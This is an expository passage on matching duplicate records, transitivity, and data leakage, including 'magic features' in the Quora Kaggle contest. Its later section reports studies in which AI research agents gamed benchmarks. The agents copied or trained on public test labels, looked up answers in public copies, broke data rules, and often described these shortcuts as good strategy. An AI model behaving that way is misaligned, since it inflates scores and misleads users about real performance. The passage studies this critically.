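| A, B and C together | 0.288 | 62% |
| A and B together, C apart | 0.108 | 23% |
| B and C together, A apart | 0.048 | 10% |
| A and C together, B apart | 0.008 | 2% |
| All three apart | 0.012 | 3% |
| Combinations that break transitivity | 0.536 | – |

More than half of the original probability went to combinations that cannot occur. Excluding them raises the probability that A matches C from 40% to 64%, which changes the answer to "match". The probabilities for the other two pairs fall slightly, to 85% and 72%. *Probabilistic Coreference in Information Extraction* uses this calculation to combine judgements about pairs of records that a program has extracted from text.

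The result depends on how strongly the classifier rejects A–C. If it gave that pair only 10%, the most probable grouping would have A and B together and C apart, so B–C would be the answer to change. Taking the transitive closure of the classifier's answers would put all three headlines together in both cases, since it ignores the evidence against A–C. The calculation also has a weakness. A classifier's mistakes on related pairs may have a common cause, such as a misleading phrase in B, and multiplying the probabilities then counts the same evidence twice.

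If A matches B with probability 0.9 and B matches C with probability 0.8, both matches must hold with probability at least 0.7, so A must match C with probability at least 0.7. The classifier's figure of 0.4 therefore violates the laws of probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves, without assuming independence, that for any set of probabilities that violates these laws, there is a set that obeys them and scores better however the facts turn out. This holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people expect their best score when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

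Under squared error, for instance, the probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 always get a lower penalty than 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If all three headlines match, the total penalty falls from 0.41 to 0.38, and if only A and B match, it falls from 0.81 to 0.78. It also falls for the other three possible groupings. This is about the strongest support that joint judgement could have, but it applies to probabilities, whereas a contest like ByteDance's scores labels. In this example, the improved probability for A–C is exactly 50%, which doesn't help in choosing its label.

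Finkel and Manning tested joint judgement against a baseline that accepted every pair with a predicted match probability above 50%, then took the transitive closure. The baseline can group "John Smith" with "Jane Smith" because each seems to match a plain "Smith". The joint method instead searched for the most probable set of labels that obeyed the positive rule.

The evaluation used precision (the share of claimed matches that are right), recall (the share of true matches that the system finds) and F-measure, which combines the two. On one collection of news articles, the joint method raised the F-measure over pairs from 39.4% to 55.9%. Precision rose from 31.1% to 76.1%, while recall fell from 54.0% to 44.2%. The joint method did worse than the baseline on an older measure, but that measure can give a very high score to a program that puts every expression in a document into one group.

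Both systems' final labels were transitive, so the gain came from weighing the evidence for and against each link and does not show that closure alone improves predictions.

The benefit also depends on how good the classifier is. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, asked fairly small language models whether pairs of expressions in biomedical texts referred to the same thing, then imposed transitivity on the answers. With multiple-choice questions, this removed 72,303 violations and raised the F-measure from 0.721 to 0.759. After further training on the task, the model reached 0.883 without the rule and 0.887 with it. A prompting method that scored only 0.357 without the rule fell to 0.305 with it. Enforcing transitivity can lower a poor classifier's score because the joint calculation relies on bad evidence, and it adds little to a very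 good classifier because there is little to correct, much as in the fake-news contest.

In *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, Mazumdar and Saha (2017) explain in theory how other pairs can correct a mistake. They consider a source that answers whether two items belong together, is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Since repeating a question can't correct a mistake, we can instead ask about other members of the same group. Suppose each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If we compare a new headline with five headlines known to be about the same story, the majority answer is right about 94% of the time.

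Small groups don't offer enough comparisons to correct errors through consistency. Mazumdar and Saha give an example with three items, where the middle one belongs with either the first or the third. Only a few questions can settle which, and if the answers to those are wrong, asking about other items won't help.

### Saving questions in a crowdsourcing experiment

Consistency can also save labour. Wang and colleagues tested their deduction algorithm with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. One dataset, Paper, had 997 records of research publications. The other, Product, combined 1,081 records from one online shop with 1,092 from another. Software first discarded pairs that looked too different to match, which left 29,281 pairs in Paper and 3,154 in Product.

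Workers received the pairs in batches of 20. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. In one run they judged every pair, and in the other they judged only those whose labels the algorithm could not infer from earlier answers.

| | Paper, every pair | Paper, with inference | Product, every pair | Product, with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches | 1,465 | 52 | 158 | 144 |
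| Hours to finish | 755 | 32 | 22 | 30 |
| Precision | 68.82% | 62.96% | 95.69% | 94.70% |
| Recall | 95.03% | 90.47% | 68.94% | 68.82% |
| F-measure | 79.83% | 74.25% | 80.14% | 79.71% |

On the Paper dataset, the rules cut the number of batches by 96.5% but lowered the F-measure by 5.6 points. At two cents per worker per batch, the bill fell from about $88 to about $3. On the Product dataset, they cut the number of batches by about 9% with almost no loss of quality, but the work took eight hours longer because some questions had to wait for the answers to others.

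The difference comes from the size of the clusters. A cluster of k matching records contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but k − 1 matches are enough to connect them all, so the number of questions falls by a factor of k/2. The largest cluster in Paper had 102 records, so 101 questions could replace 5,151. A cluster of three needs two questions instead of three, and a cluster of two still needs one. Product consists mostly of very small clusters. The negative rule also saves more questions when clusters are large, because one non-match settles every pair between two clusters.

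The order of the questions also affects how many workers must answer. If workers first answer that A does not match C and B does not match C, they still have to compare A with B. But if they first answer that A matches B, comparing either one with C settles the remaining pair. Wang and colleagues prove that asking about all the true matches first requires the fewest questions. Since the true matches aren't known in advance, they started with the pairs that looked most alike, which came close to the best order in simulations.

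They attribute the loss of quality on Paper to wrong answers that led to further wrong labels, and their figures also suggest this. With perfect answers and the best possible order, Paper would need 1,065 questions, but the 52 batches contained at most 1,040. Wrong answers must have made some necessary questions appear unnecessary, most likely by merging clusters that should have stayed apart, so part of the saving came from these errors.

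The experiment shows that inference can replace a great deal of human work when many records describe the same thing. The inferred labels were somewhat worse than direct judgements on the Paper dataset, and the experiment does not show that they are better elsewhere. A contestant cannot get further human judgements about the test set, so they must choose between an inferred label and a classifier's guess.

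Gruenheid, Nushi and colleagues (2015), in *Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd*, objected to methods that assume crowd workers never make mistakes. In their example, workers compare pictures of seals and sea lions. The adults are easy to tell apart, but the young look alike, and three of five workers say the two young animals are the same species. If a method accepts the majority vote and then applies the positive rule, it puts all four animals in one group, even though the vote was close and comparing the adults would expose the mistake.

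Gruenheid and colleagues keep the votes for and against each match, and weigh chains that suggest a match against chains that suggest a non-match. They report that this improves quality by at least 20% on two real datasets, compared with methods that do not allow for errors in the votes. Their work supports using the connections between pairs, but not assuming that one chain of matches always outweighs direct evidence against a match.

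The same choice arises now that language models do much of this matching. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) presents the positive and negative rules as a way to ask a model fewer questions. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) notes that with transitive closure, one false match can join unrelated clusters.

Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, compared closure with a more cautious way of grouping records and found both large gains and large losses. On Cora, the collection that Wang and colleagues call Paper, closure raised the F-measure from 0.321 to 0.885. On a set of five million records, it lowered the F-measure from 0.667 to 0.002. Pavani and colleagues conclude that closure is safe when the cautious method's precision is above 0.9, but on a set of geographical settlements, where that precision was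 0.994, closure still lowered the F-measure from 0.889 to 0.771.

### Adding inferred pairs to the Quora data

Inferred labels can also become training examples, which is how the Meituan team used them in the fake-news contest. To measure the effect on Quora Question Pairs, Chen and colleagues built the signed graph, added the pairs that followed from the rules, and trained BERT on the original and the enlarged data.

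They looked for mistakes in the labels using structural balance, the theory of friendly and hostile links. The version they used allows any number of groups and rules out only closed loops with exactly one non-match. They found 88 non-matches inside clusters of duplicates in the training set and two in the test set, and changed all 90 to matches.

The rules produced more than 250,000 new pairs, but the mix of labels was very different in the two parts of the data:

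| | Original pairs | Inferred pairs | Share of duplicates among the inferred pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 363,846 | 221,030 | 39% |
| Test set | 40,430 | 30,304 | 91% |

Chen and colleagues trained BERT five times on each version of the training set and reported the average accuracy. "Augmented" means the set includes the inferred pairs.

| Training set | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the augmented test set |
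|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.35% | 89.72% |
| Original, with 88 labels flipped | 90.15% | 93.47% |
| Augmented | 90.61% | 93.89% |
| Augmented, with 88 labels flipped | 90.96% | 94.21% |

The most striking result is the drop in error rate on the augmented test set, from about 10% to below 6%. Part of this drop is an artifact of the labelling, because the same rules labelled the extra pairs in both the training and test sets. If a chain of duplicates wrongly connects two questions, the rules label that pair "duplicate" in the test set, and a model trained on similar mistakes gets credit for repeating them.

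Accuracy on the inferred test pairs alone rises from about 89% with the original training data to about 98% with the augmented data. These figures are calculated from the two columns, assuming that the augmented test set contains the whole original one. A program that always answered "duplicate" would score 91% on the inferred pairs.

The second row of the table is hard to explain. Flipping 88 labels, about one in 4,100, seems to have raised accuracy on the augmented test set by 3.75 points, or roughly 2,650 more correct answers. Judging by the reported F-measures, about half of the improvement on the inferred pairs came from non-duplicates, even though every flip changed a non-duplicate into a duplicate. Something else probably differed between the runs. If we use the second row as the baseline for the fourth, adding inferred pairs raised accuracy on that test set by 0.74 points, far less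 than the headline result suggests.

The original test set is better evidence, since its labels came from people and not from the rules. Accuracy there rose by 0.26 of a point with the inferred pairs and by 0.61 with the inferred pairs and flips together. But the model trained on the original data scored 90.35% on the original test set and 90.09% on a copy with two flipped labels. Two labels out of 40,430 can change accuracy by only 0.005 of a point, so the difference between those scores is unexplained, and it is as large as the gain from the inferred pairs alone. The combined gain is more convincing, though still modest.

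Some of that gain might also come from overriding predictions indirectly, by training the model on inferred labels for test pairs. Many Quora questions occur in several pairs, so a pair inferred from training labels may also be in the original test set. Chen and colleagues do not mention removing such pairs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions.

### The ninety flipped labels

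Chen and colleagues describe the flips as corrections and list all 90 pairs. Some plainly are corrections. For example, annotators had labelled "What is the color of the sun?" and "What is the colour of the Sun?" as different questions, and had done the same with two ways of asking how to find out who has unfollowed you on Instagram.

Other flips turn a correct label into a wrong one. Quora's criterion for duplicates is that the same answer should serve both questions, but the procedure labelled "When do people usually get married?" a duplicate of "Why do people get married?" It did the same with questions about whether hamsters can eat carrot and whether they can eat honey, and with questions about which superpower people would like to have and which they would not want. It also labelled two questions as duplicates when they compared the same printer with different models.

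By a rough count, a third of the 88 training flips are clear repairs and a quarter are clear mistakes. Whether the rest are repairs depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. Neither of the test flips is a clear repair. One equates "Do running increase your height?" with "How can you increase your height?", and the other equates comparing the Gobi to other deserts in general with comparing it to the Gibson Desert.

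These mistakes follow from always changing the non-match. Suppose every label has the same small chance of error, independently of the others, and a chain of two matches contradicts a non-match. The error is equally likely to be in any of the three labels, so flipping the non-match is right only about one time in three. With a chain of four matches, it is right about one time in five. If being a duplicate is transitive, at least one label in the chain connecting the two questions in the marriage example must have been wrong, because the direct label was correct.

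The false match behind a bad flip may also have merged two whole groups of questions. The conflict appeared only because an annotator had directly labelled one of the pairs between those groups. Where no such label existed, the procedure added false duplicates without warning.

The claim that the method repairs mislabelled data therefore needs qualification. The flips made the labels consistent, but in many cases by changing the correct label and keeping the mistake. They can't have done much direct damage to the training set, since they affected only 88 labels, and the small improvement on the original test set could have happened even if some flips were wrong.

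A more cautious use of the rule is still defensible. If the relation is transitive, each conflict means that at least one label in a short list is wrong, so an annotator knows where to look. Chen and colleagues suggest inspecting or removing the conflicting pairs as alternatives to flipping their labels, and treating other labels on the same questions as suspect.

Automatic flips would also be safer if they required more evidence than a single chain. When two separate chains of two matches contradict the same non-match, the non-match can be correct only if both chains contain an error. If each label has a 2% chance of error, flipping the non-match would be right more than 90% of the time.

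## The case that such structure is leakage

The argument for the override assumes that the known labels are available and relies on what follows from them. Those who call it leakage ask whether anyone would have those labels, or even the list of pairs, when a real system has to answer. If not, the score measures performance in a situation that never arises, even if the reasoning is sound.

### What a model may legitimately use

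In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012) define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. The target is what the model predicts, here the label of a pair. What is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so they start by stating that purpose explicitly. UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* gives a simpler test: a model should not learn from information that would be unavailable at prediction time.

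A public collection of US flight records contains a clear example of leakage. The task is to predict whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and one of the eight inputs is the departure time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that this is the time the plane actually left. Nobody knows this time before departure, so a model that uses it will look better than any real forecast could be.

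*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. Such a relationship will be missing from the population that the researchers want to make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that report leakage, affecting a total of 294 studies in 17 fields. One of those studies predicted high blood pressure from data that included the patients' blood-pressure drugs.

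This adds a second condition to the test. A model must have the input when it makes the prediction, and the input must still relate to the answer in the same way.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count dependence between training and test examples as leakage, unless the researchers' claim is about a setting with the same dependence. In one of their examples, a study of tissue images made a claim about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but its training and test sets contained images of the same patients. That split would have been appropriate if the claim had been about further images of those patients.

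### Two kinds of structure, two answers

Suppose someone posts question C on Quora, and Quora needs to check whether it duplicates an older question A. To apply the positive rule, Quora needs the labels of A–B and B–C for some question B. It may have had the A–B label for years, but it has the B–C label only if somebody has already compared C with B. A minute after C appears, nobody has, so the rule yields nothing. If a moderator merged C with B an hour ago, Quora has both labels, and concluding that C also duplicates A is an ordinary use of its records.

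If duplication is transitive, this inference is valid regardless of how the pairs entered the dataset, so the only remaining doubt is whether the labels would be available.

Quora could probably count something similar to the number of partners that A and C share, since it could log every pair that its software proposes for comparison. But that count would help only if shared partners indicated duplicates in Quora's log as they do in the dataset, where the pattern comes from how someone chose the pairs. A pairing feature can therefore be available and still fail the test. It can also pass where an inferred label fails, as the table shows.

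| What the system has when it must answer | Inferred label | Pairing feature |
|---|---|---|
| A new question that nobody has compared with any other | unavailable | unavailable |
| A new question that a moderator has already linked to an old one | legitimate | unreliable, unless the site picks pairs as the dataset's builders did |
| A batch of unlabelled pairs of new questions, picked by the same procedure as the training pairs | unavailable | legitimate |
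| A contest's test file that shares many questions with the training file | usable | usable |

Contestants can use both kinds of structure and rarely have a reason to separate them. Calling all of this structure leakage, or none of it, ignores the two middle rows.

Legitimate information can also have little practical value. ByteDance can withdraw an article once a person has confirmed that its new headline repeats one known fake. Inferring that the headline also matches a second version of the same fake raises a contest score but doesn't help the company.

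### The Quora competition of 2017

The best-known dispute over these features arose in the Kaggle contest on Quora question pairs. Quora wanted to detect questions with the same intent, because duplicates scatter the answers across several pages. Contestants received more than 404,000 labelled pairs and a test file of more than two million unlabelled pairs.

Most of the pairs in the test file were not real. According to a copy of Kaggle's data note in *JKISeason3 30*, Kaggle had added computer-generated pairs to prevent cheating and did not count them in the scoring. Kaggle also warned that the labels came from human experts who could reasonably disagree, and that some labels would be wrong.

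For each pair, contestants submitted a probability that the two questions were duplicates. The score was the log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the contestant gave the correct answer. Lower scores are better. For a single pair, −ln(q) is 0.105 when q is 90%, 0.693 when q is 50%, and 2.303 when q is 10%.

InData Labs' *How to Win Kaggle Competition Based on an NLP Task* (2017), by a team that won a silver medal, reports that the organisers expected contestants to work mainly with the text. But the team found that two pairing features were very strong: the number of neighbours that the two questions share and how often each question occurs. Another source, a contestant's notebook titled *Question Occurrence Frequencies*, states that questions that occur more often "are more likely to be duplicates". This is the selection bias that Zhang and colleagues later examined.

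Contestants called these "magic features" and soon found more. InData Labs used PageRank, which was first developed for web pages and gives a node a high value if other high-value nodes link to it. Another magic feature was a question's k-core number, the largest k for which the question belongs to a group whose members each have at least k partners inside the group.

The features worked better with a larger graph, so contestants built it from the test pairs as well as the training pairs. *Identifying duplicate questions on Quora*, a Towards Data Science article by a contestant who finished in the top 12%, calls this acceptable because the features use no labels. It also reports that the test pairs contributed a great deal. Kapoor and Narayanan's stricter scheme treats any processing step that uses the training and test sets together as a failure to separate them, even if the step uses no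 labels.

The generated pairs strengthen the objection in this case. Kaggle made up most of the pairs in the test file, so a count over the whole file mixes them with genuine Quora pairs. The value of a "magic feature" for a given question therefore depended partly on how Kaggle produced its decoys. Quora could not have calculated that value for a new question, because nothing on its site corresponds to it.

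#### The argument over publication

As the features spread, contestants argued over whether the people who found them should publish them to make the contest fairer. The Towards Data Science account calls these discussions heated and the graph features a spoilsport in a contest about language.

Some contestants did publish, including Jared Turkewitz, who shared the frequency counts in a public notebook and advertised a gain of 0.03 in its title. Others adopted the counts, including Wrosinski, whose *Kaggle Quora Questions Pairs Competition* describes part of the entry that came 14th. The feature list in that repository, *Kaggle Quora*, puts Turkewitz's counts under the heading "Magic Features".

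Publishing the pattern made the contest fairer, because rank then depended less on who had noticed it. But it didn't make the scores more informative, because once every serious team had the counts, the top teams all scored higher than the same models could have from the text alone.

#### How much the features were worth

A gain of 0.03 was large for this contest. *Kaggle: Quora Question Pairs* (Pang, Fan and colleagues, 2017) describes the entry that came fourth out of 3,396. The entry's best single model had a final log loss of 0.13067. Combining many models and adjusting the results lowered this to 0.11768, an improvement of 0.013. The advertised gain from simple counting is more than twice as large. The comparison is rough, because a weak model is easier to improve than a strong one, and Turkewitz's figure is for one starting model.

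Pang and colleagues used graph features but do not report a score without them, so we can't tell from their account how much of the fourth-place result came from the structure of the data.

Structure also affected their final step. Contestants had worked out from the scores of constant predictions that only about 16% or 17% of the scored test pairs were duplicates, compared with more than a third of the training pairs. A model trained on one mix and tested on the other gives probabilities that are too high. The usual correction multiplies the odds of a match by a constant:

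new odds = old odds × [s′/(1 − s′)] / [s/(1 − s)]

Here s is the share of duplicates in training and s′ the share in the test set. With a third in training and a sixth in the test set, the factor is 0.4, so a prediction of 50% (odds of 1) drops to 29%. The effect on log loss can be large. Someone who gives every test pair the same probability, without reading the questions, would score 0.52 with a probability of one third and 0.45 with one sixth.

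Pang and colleagues went further by grouping the pairs by clique size and rescaling each group separately. A clique is a set of questions in which every two are paired with each other, so its size is another property of the graph. The final probability therefore depended on both the models' scores for the text and the size of the clique containing the two questions.

InData Labs lists such local rescaling among the ingredients of a winning entry, together with corrections based on transitivity. According to Towards Data Science, many top entries used transitivity in some form. For each question in a pair, a simple version averaged the predicted probabilities that it matched the other question's neighbours. That version needs no known labels, only the classifier's predictions for a large set of connected pairs. A company that processes pairs in batches could therefore use it, but one that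 has to judge a single new pair on its own could not.

#### Features that hide in the text and the numbering

Leaving out the graph features does not produce a score free of leakage. InData Labs notes that some text methods use question frequency implicitly. TF-IDF, for example, gives less weight to words that are common across a collection, so if one question appears dozens of times in the file, the weights of its words fall. A model trained on these weights can learn how often the question occurs, even if its designer never included frequency as a feature.

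The identification numbers of the training questions also helped predict duplicates. If older questions have smaller numbers, the share of duplicates fell over time, perhaps because Quora's own software got better at preventing them. The test file had no such numbers, but some contestants tried to reconstruct them. A question's age meets one condition of the test, because Quora always has that information. It may not meet the other, because whether age continues to predict duplication depends on how Quora changes its software.

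### The reply that contestants followed the rules

The contestants had good grounds to deny cheating. Kaggle gave them the test question pairs, asked for the lowest log loss on them and awarded medals on that basis. Counting how often a question occurs requires no hidden labels. Teams described these features openly and kept their places. Anyone who refused to use them would have lost to people who did, with no way to tell the organisers why their score was lower.

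Using this structure is legitimate in one version of the task, which researchers call transductive learning. If a company has one fixed file of pairs and only wants the most accurate labels for that file, it can use the structure because the file is available when the predictions are needed.

Quora, however, had no use for the predictions themselves. The organisers already had labels for the genuine test pairs, since they needed them to score the entries, and nobody needed labels for the generated ones. Quora could learn from the contest which methods would work on questions that people had not yet asked, and the score was useful only as evidence of that.

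InData Labs, which won its medal partly with these features, shared the doubt. It wrote that the contestants' solutions would not work in practice if the patterns were not typical of Quora's whole collection of questions. It named an entry with a single neural network as the most suitable for real use. The winners, by contrast, had used more than 1,000 features and combined hundreds of models.

The scores may be inflated even if the contestants did nothing wrong. Whoever chose the pairs and the scoring method is responsible. Contestants can't fix the dataset, and the prizes reward them for finding its flaws before anyone else does.

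Kapoor and Narayanan treat contests separately from scientific research, partly because an impartial third party creates the data and holds back the evaluation set. Holding it back prevents contestants from peeking at labels, but it doesn't help when the leak is in the data the organisers hand out. Kaufman and colleagues had cited controversies in two earlier contests, the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. In the second, contestants had to predict links between anonymous users, and the winning team, which included Narayanan, did so partly by working out who the users were.

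### What a high score can show

A score depends only on the predictions and the labels. Two systems that give the same answers get the same score, even if one compares the meaning of the questions and the other counts edges in a graph.

With the six headlines, the classifier that relied on shared words got two of the four test pairs right, and the one that counted shared partners got three. Someone choosing on accuracy alone would pick the second, even though it doesn't use the text of the headlines.

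A high score is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system without understanding would be unlikely to get it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system understands the questions. If a system that understands them has a 90% chance of a high score, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance, then a high score raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 90%. But if pairing features give the system without understanding an 80% chance of the same score, the probability rises only to 53%.

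One can object that Quora wanted to find duplicates, whether or not the classifier understood the questions. If counting neighbours found duplicates on the live site, the company would have good reason to use that method. Many useful predictors involve no understanding. A spam filter, for example, can work very well by checking the sender's address and ignoring the text of the message.

This objection is right about usefulness, so the argument must be narrower. A benchmark score can be used to support the claim that a system understands the sentences, or the claim that it will perform as well on new data. Pairing features undermine the first claim whenever they contribute to the score, but they undermine the second only if the pattern is absent in use. Inferred labels also undermine the first claim, because a correct answer supplied by the rules doesn't show whether the classifier could have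 found it. Whether they undermine the second depends on whether the labels needed for the inference would be available in use.

### AI agents that find shortcuts in data

In 2017, contestants found the Quora features by hand and argued about them in public. Companies now give similar tasks to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, checks the score and tries again. These agents often take shortcuts too, and people may see only the score.

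In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent developed at Meta on 20 machine-learning tasks, and the agent beat the best published result on 11. The team then read all the solution code. They found no problem in six of the 11, including four tasks on the properties of molecules, but had concerns about the other five.

The most serious case was FinQA, a set of questions about finance. The agent looked up the answers in a public copy and got a perfect score, while the best published result was 78%. In another task it trained on the benchmark's test examples, and in a third it used a model whose training data probably included the test problems. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that "aggregate scores cannot distinguish genuine methodological improvement from data contamination".

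The remaining two cases involve SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say how the two sentences are related. The agent chose language models that other researchers had already trained on natural language inference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not call this explicit leakage, and it is legitimate by the availability test, since anyone who wanted to compare sentences could download the same models. Their concern is that people might credit the score to a new method when it reflects a good choice of model.

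#### Labels in plain sight

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a cruder shortcut on a larger scale. They adapted 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle contests, and gave them to 13 agents. Each task had a training set, a public evaluation set whose labels the agent could read, and a private set that it never saw. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

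In 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), the agent exploited the public labels to raise the public score instead of improving the model. This happened at least once on every task. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but its results for the different model families fit 403. The agent copied the labels into its predictions in about half of the exploitative rounds and trained on them in nearly half. Another language model made these judgements. It agreed with people on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were missed exploits.

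In a small preliminary experiment with census data, two agents reached 100% accuracy on the public set in all ten runs, while their accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. A user who saw only the public score would have thought the model was perfect.

More capable agents exploited more often. The rank correlation between an agent's performance on private data and its rate of exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds. In a smaller test with four agents and three tasks, all 12 runs were exploitative under the normal prompt, compared with one of 12 when the prompt explicitly banned any use of the public labels. As in the Quora contest, much of the exploitation occurred when the instructions asked for a better score and did not rule out the shortcut.

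Copying a label is far cruder than inferring one from a chain of matches. The study shows that agents will use label information when they have access to it, but it doesn't show how often they would build a pair graph.

#### Features computed from the test batch

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found something closer to the Quora features. In the 312 runs of their main experiment, three agents working with two language models had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. A hidden set of a million flights determined the score. The rules required the program to calculate its statistics only from the training data, not from the flights whose delays it was predicting.

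Ten of the 312 runs (3%) broke the data rules, either in this way or by training on a labelled file meant for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores, so anyone who kept the best-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770, where the score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

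Batch statistics, like a graph built from unlabelled test pairs, use no test labels but make the prediction for one example depend on which other examples are tested with it.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka add that breaking a data rule is not the same as contaminating the test, because no agent saw the hidden flights. The evaluation file contained labelled flights from the same year as the hidden set, so training on it may have produced a program that really was better for that year. But even when a program follows the rules, its gains can be specific to its test set. On flights from the following year, the delivered programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code.

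#### Recurring entities

The closest parallel to recurring questions comes from Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, who planted shortcuts in artificial datasets and measured how often agents took them. In one of their three tasks, the examples come from entities such as users or devices, and the same entities appear in the training set and the public test set. The value to predict for an example from entity e is

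y = βᵀx + b + noise.

A model can learn the term βᵀx, which depends on the example's features x. The offset b is a random number specific to each entity and independent of the features. An agent can learn a known entity's offset only from that entity's training examples, for instance by averaging their values.

The advantage can be large. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that uses only the features can't get its typical error below about 1.02. If each entity has four training examples with nearly the same features, averaging their values reduces the error to about 0.22. On a hidden test set with new entities, the model has no training values for those entities to average, so the advantage disappears.

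In another task, each public test example had near-copies in the training set with exactly the same value. In the third, every label was a coin flip, so an agent could score well above 50% only by fitting the public test labels.

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents on 180 versions of these tasks. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution relied on a shortcut.

| | Runs judged to rely on a shortcut |
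|---|---|
| Recurring entities | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |
| All tasks | 57.1% |

The rates for individual agents ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 47%.

Half of the runs included a warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The warning lowered the overall rate only from 60% to 54%, a much smaller effect than the ban had in Chen, Lau and colleagues' experiment, possibly because copying an answer is easy to recognise as forbidden, while averaging past values for the same user looks like ordinary modelling and often is. The sample log in the agents' instructions included an attempt, marked as discarded, to "try target mean by group", which is essentially the lookup for recurring entities.

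The judges were also told to count solutions from normal optimisation that did well on the public set and badly on the hidden one, so the 57% is not a rate of deliberate cheating. Most agents mentioned the shortcut in their work, but often as a success. Of the runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on a shortcut, it described the shortcut as a good strategy in 78% and questioned its validity in only 1%.

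Without the warning, the instructions did not prohibit the entity lookup. It counts as a shortcut because Prasad and colleagues chose to put only new entities in the hidden set. If a company wanted predictions for its existing users, the average of each user's past values would be available and informative, and a model that did not use it would perform worse.

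## How much of a score can be earned without reading the text

Contestants in the Quora competition fed pairing features and text into the same models, so their results don't show how well they could have scored with the pairing features alone. Zhang and colleagues measured this by removing the text. On the headlines from ByteDance's contest, a classifier given no text was right almost as often as one given both headlines. On another of their six datasets, the same method did no better than guessing.

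### Six datasets without their text

Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of inputs. The smaller set had only the three pairing features (the frequency of each sentence and the number of partners the two share). The larger set added features of the wider graph, such as the number of three-step paths between the two sentences and the number of sentences within two or three steps of each.

It also included four measures that researchers use to predict friendships in social networks. One is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of partners two items share divided by the number of items partnered with either. In the graph of six headlines, A's partners are B, C and F, and C's are A, B and D. They share one partner, B, out of five, so the coefficient for A–C is 0.2. Another measure multiplies the two items' frequencies, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 for A–C. The other two count shared partners but give less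 weight to those with many partners.

The remaining features came from DeepWalk, a program that follows random paths through a graph and gives each item a list of numbers. Items that often appear close together on these paths get similar lists.

The classifier was a random forest, which trains many decision trees and combines their votes. It learned from the labels of the training pairs, but its inputs contained no words. The table compares its accuracy with two baselines: always choosing the most common label, and an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word. SNLI and MultiNLI are inference datasets, the Microsoft corpus contains pairs of news sentences that may be paraphrases, and SICK has labels for both inference and similarity.

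| Dataset | Most common label | Three pairing features | All graph features | LSTM reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance headlines | 68.59% | 78.24% | 85.73% | 86.45% |
| Quora | 50.00% | 79.63% | 80.47% | 82.58% |
| SICK, similarity | 50.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 70.2% |
| SNLI | 33.7% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 77.6% |
| Microsoft corpus | 66.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| SICK, inference | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 71.3% |
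| MultiNLI | 35.6% | 32.1% | 32.7% | 66.9% |

MultiNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a classifier with no useful information should be right about a third of the time, and the graph features did no better than that. On SNLI they scored five points higher than always guessing the most common label, compared with 44 points higher for the text. On the Microsoft corpus they gained 1.4 points, which could be due to chance on a test set of about 2,000 pairs.

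The graph features gained much more on Quora and ByteDance. On Quora, the LSTM beat always guessing the most common label by 33 points, and the graph features beat it by 30. On the ByteDance headlines, the margins were 18 and 17 points.

Two choices by Zhang and colleagues probably made the graph look stronger on the ByteDance headlines than it was in the contest. They split the labelled pairs at random instead of using the contest's test set, which guarantees that the test pairs follow the same pairing pattern as the training pairs. They also used the English translations of the headlines, which put their text model at a disadvantage, since Yang and colleagues had got poor results with those translations. Both choices mean that the figures are not comparable with the contest scores of about 88%.

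The LSTM is also a modest baseline by later standards. BERT reached about 90% on Quora questions, although on a different test set with a different mix of labels.

The jump from 78.24% to 85.73% on the ByteDance headlines may come partly from a crude use of nearby labels, as well as from the pairing pattern. Zhang and colleagues chose their features to prevent the classifier from memorising individual sentences, but DeepWalk's numbers can still indicate roughly where a pair lies in the graph. If most training pairs in one part of the graph are agreements, the classifier could learn to predict "agreed" for test pairs there. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much each added feature contributed, so we can't tell how large this effect was.

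### How the pairs were chosen

In their tests of the three basic features, the number of shared partners alone gave 79.66% on Quora, as much as all three features together. The other two features, the frequencies of the two sentences, gave 74.75% together. The number of shared partners was also the best single feature on the ByteDance headlines, with 76.63%. On SNLI, only the frequency of the second sentence helped.

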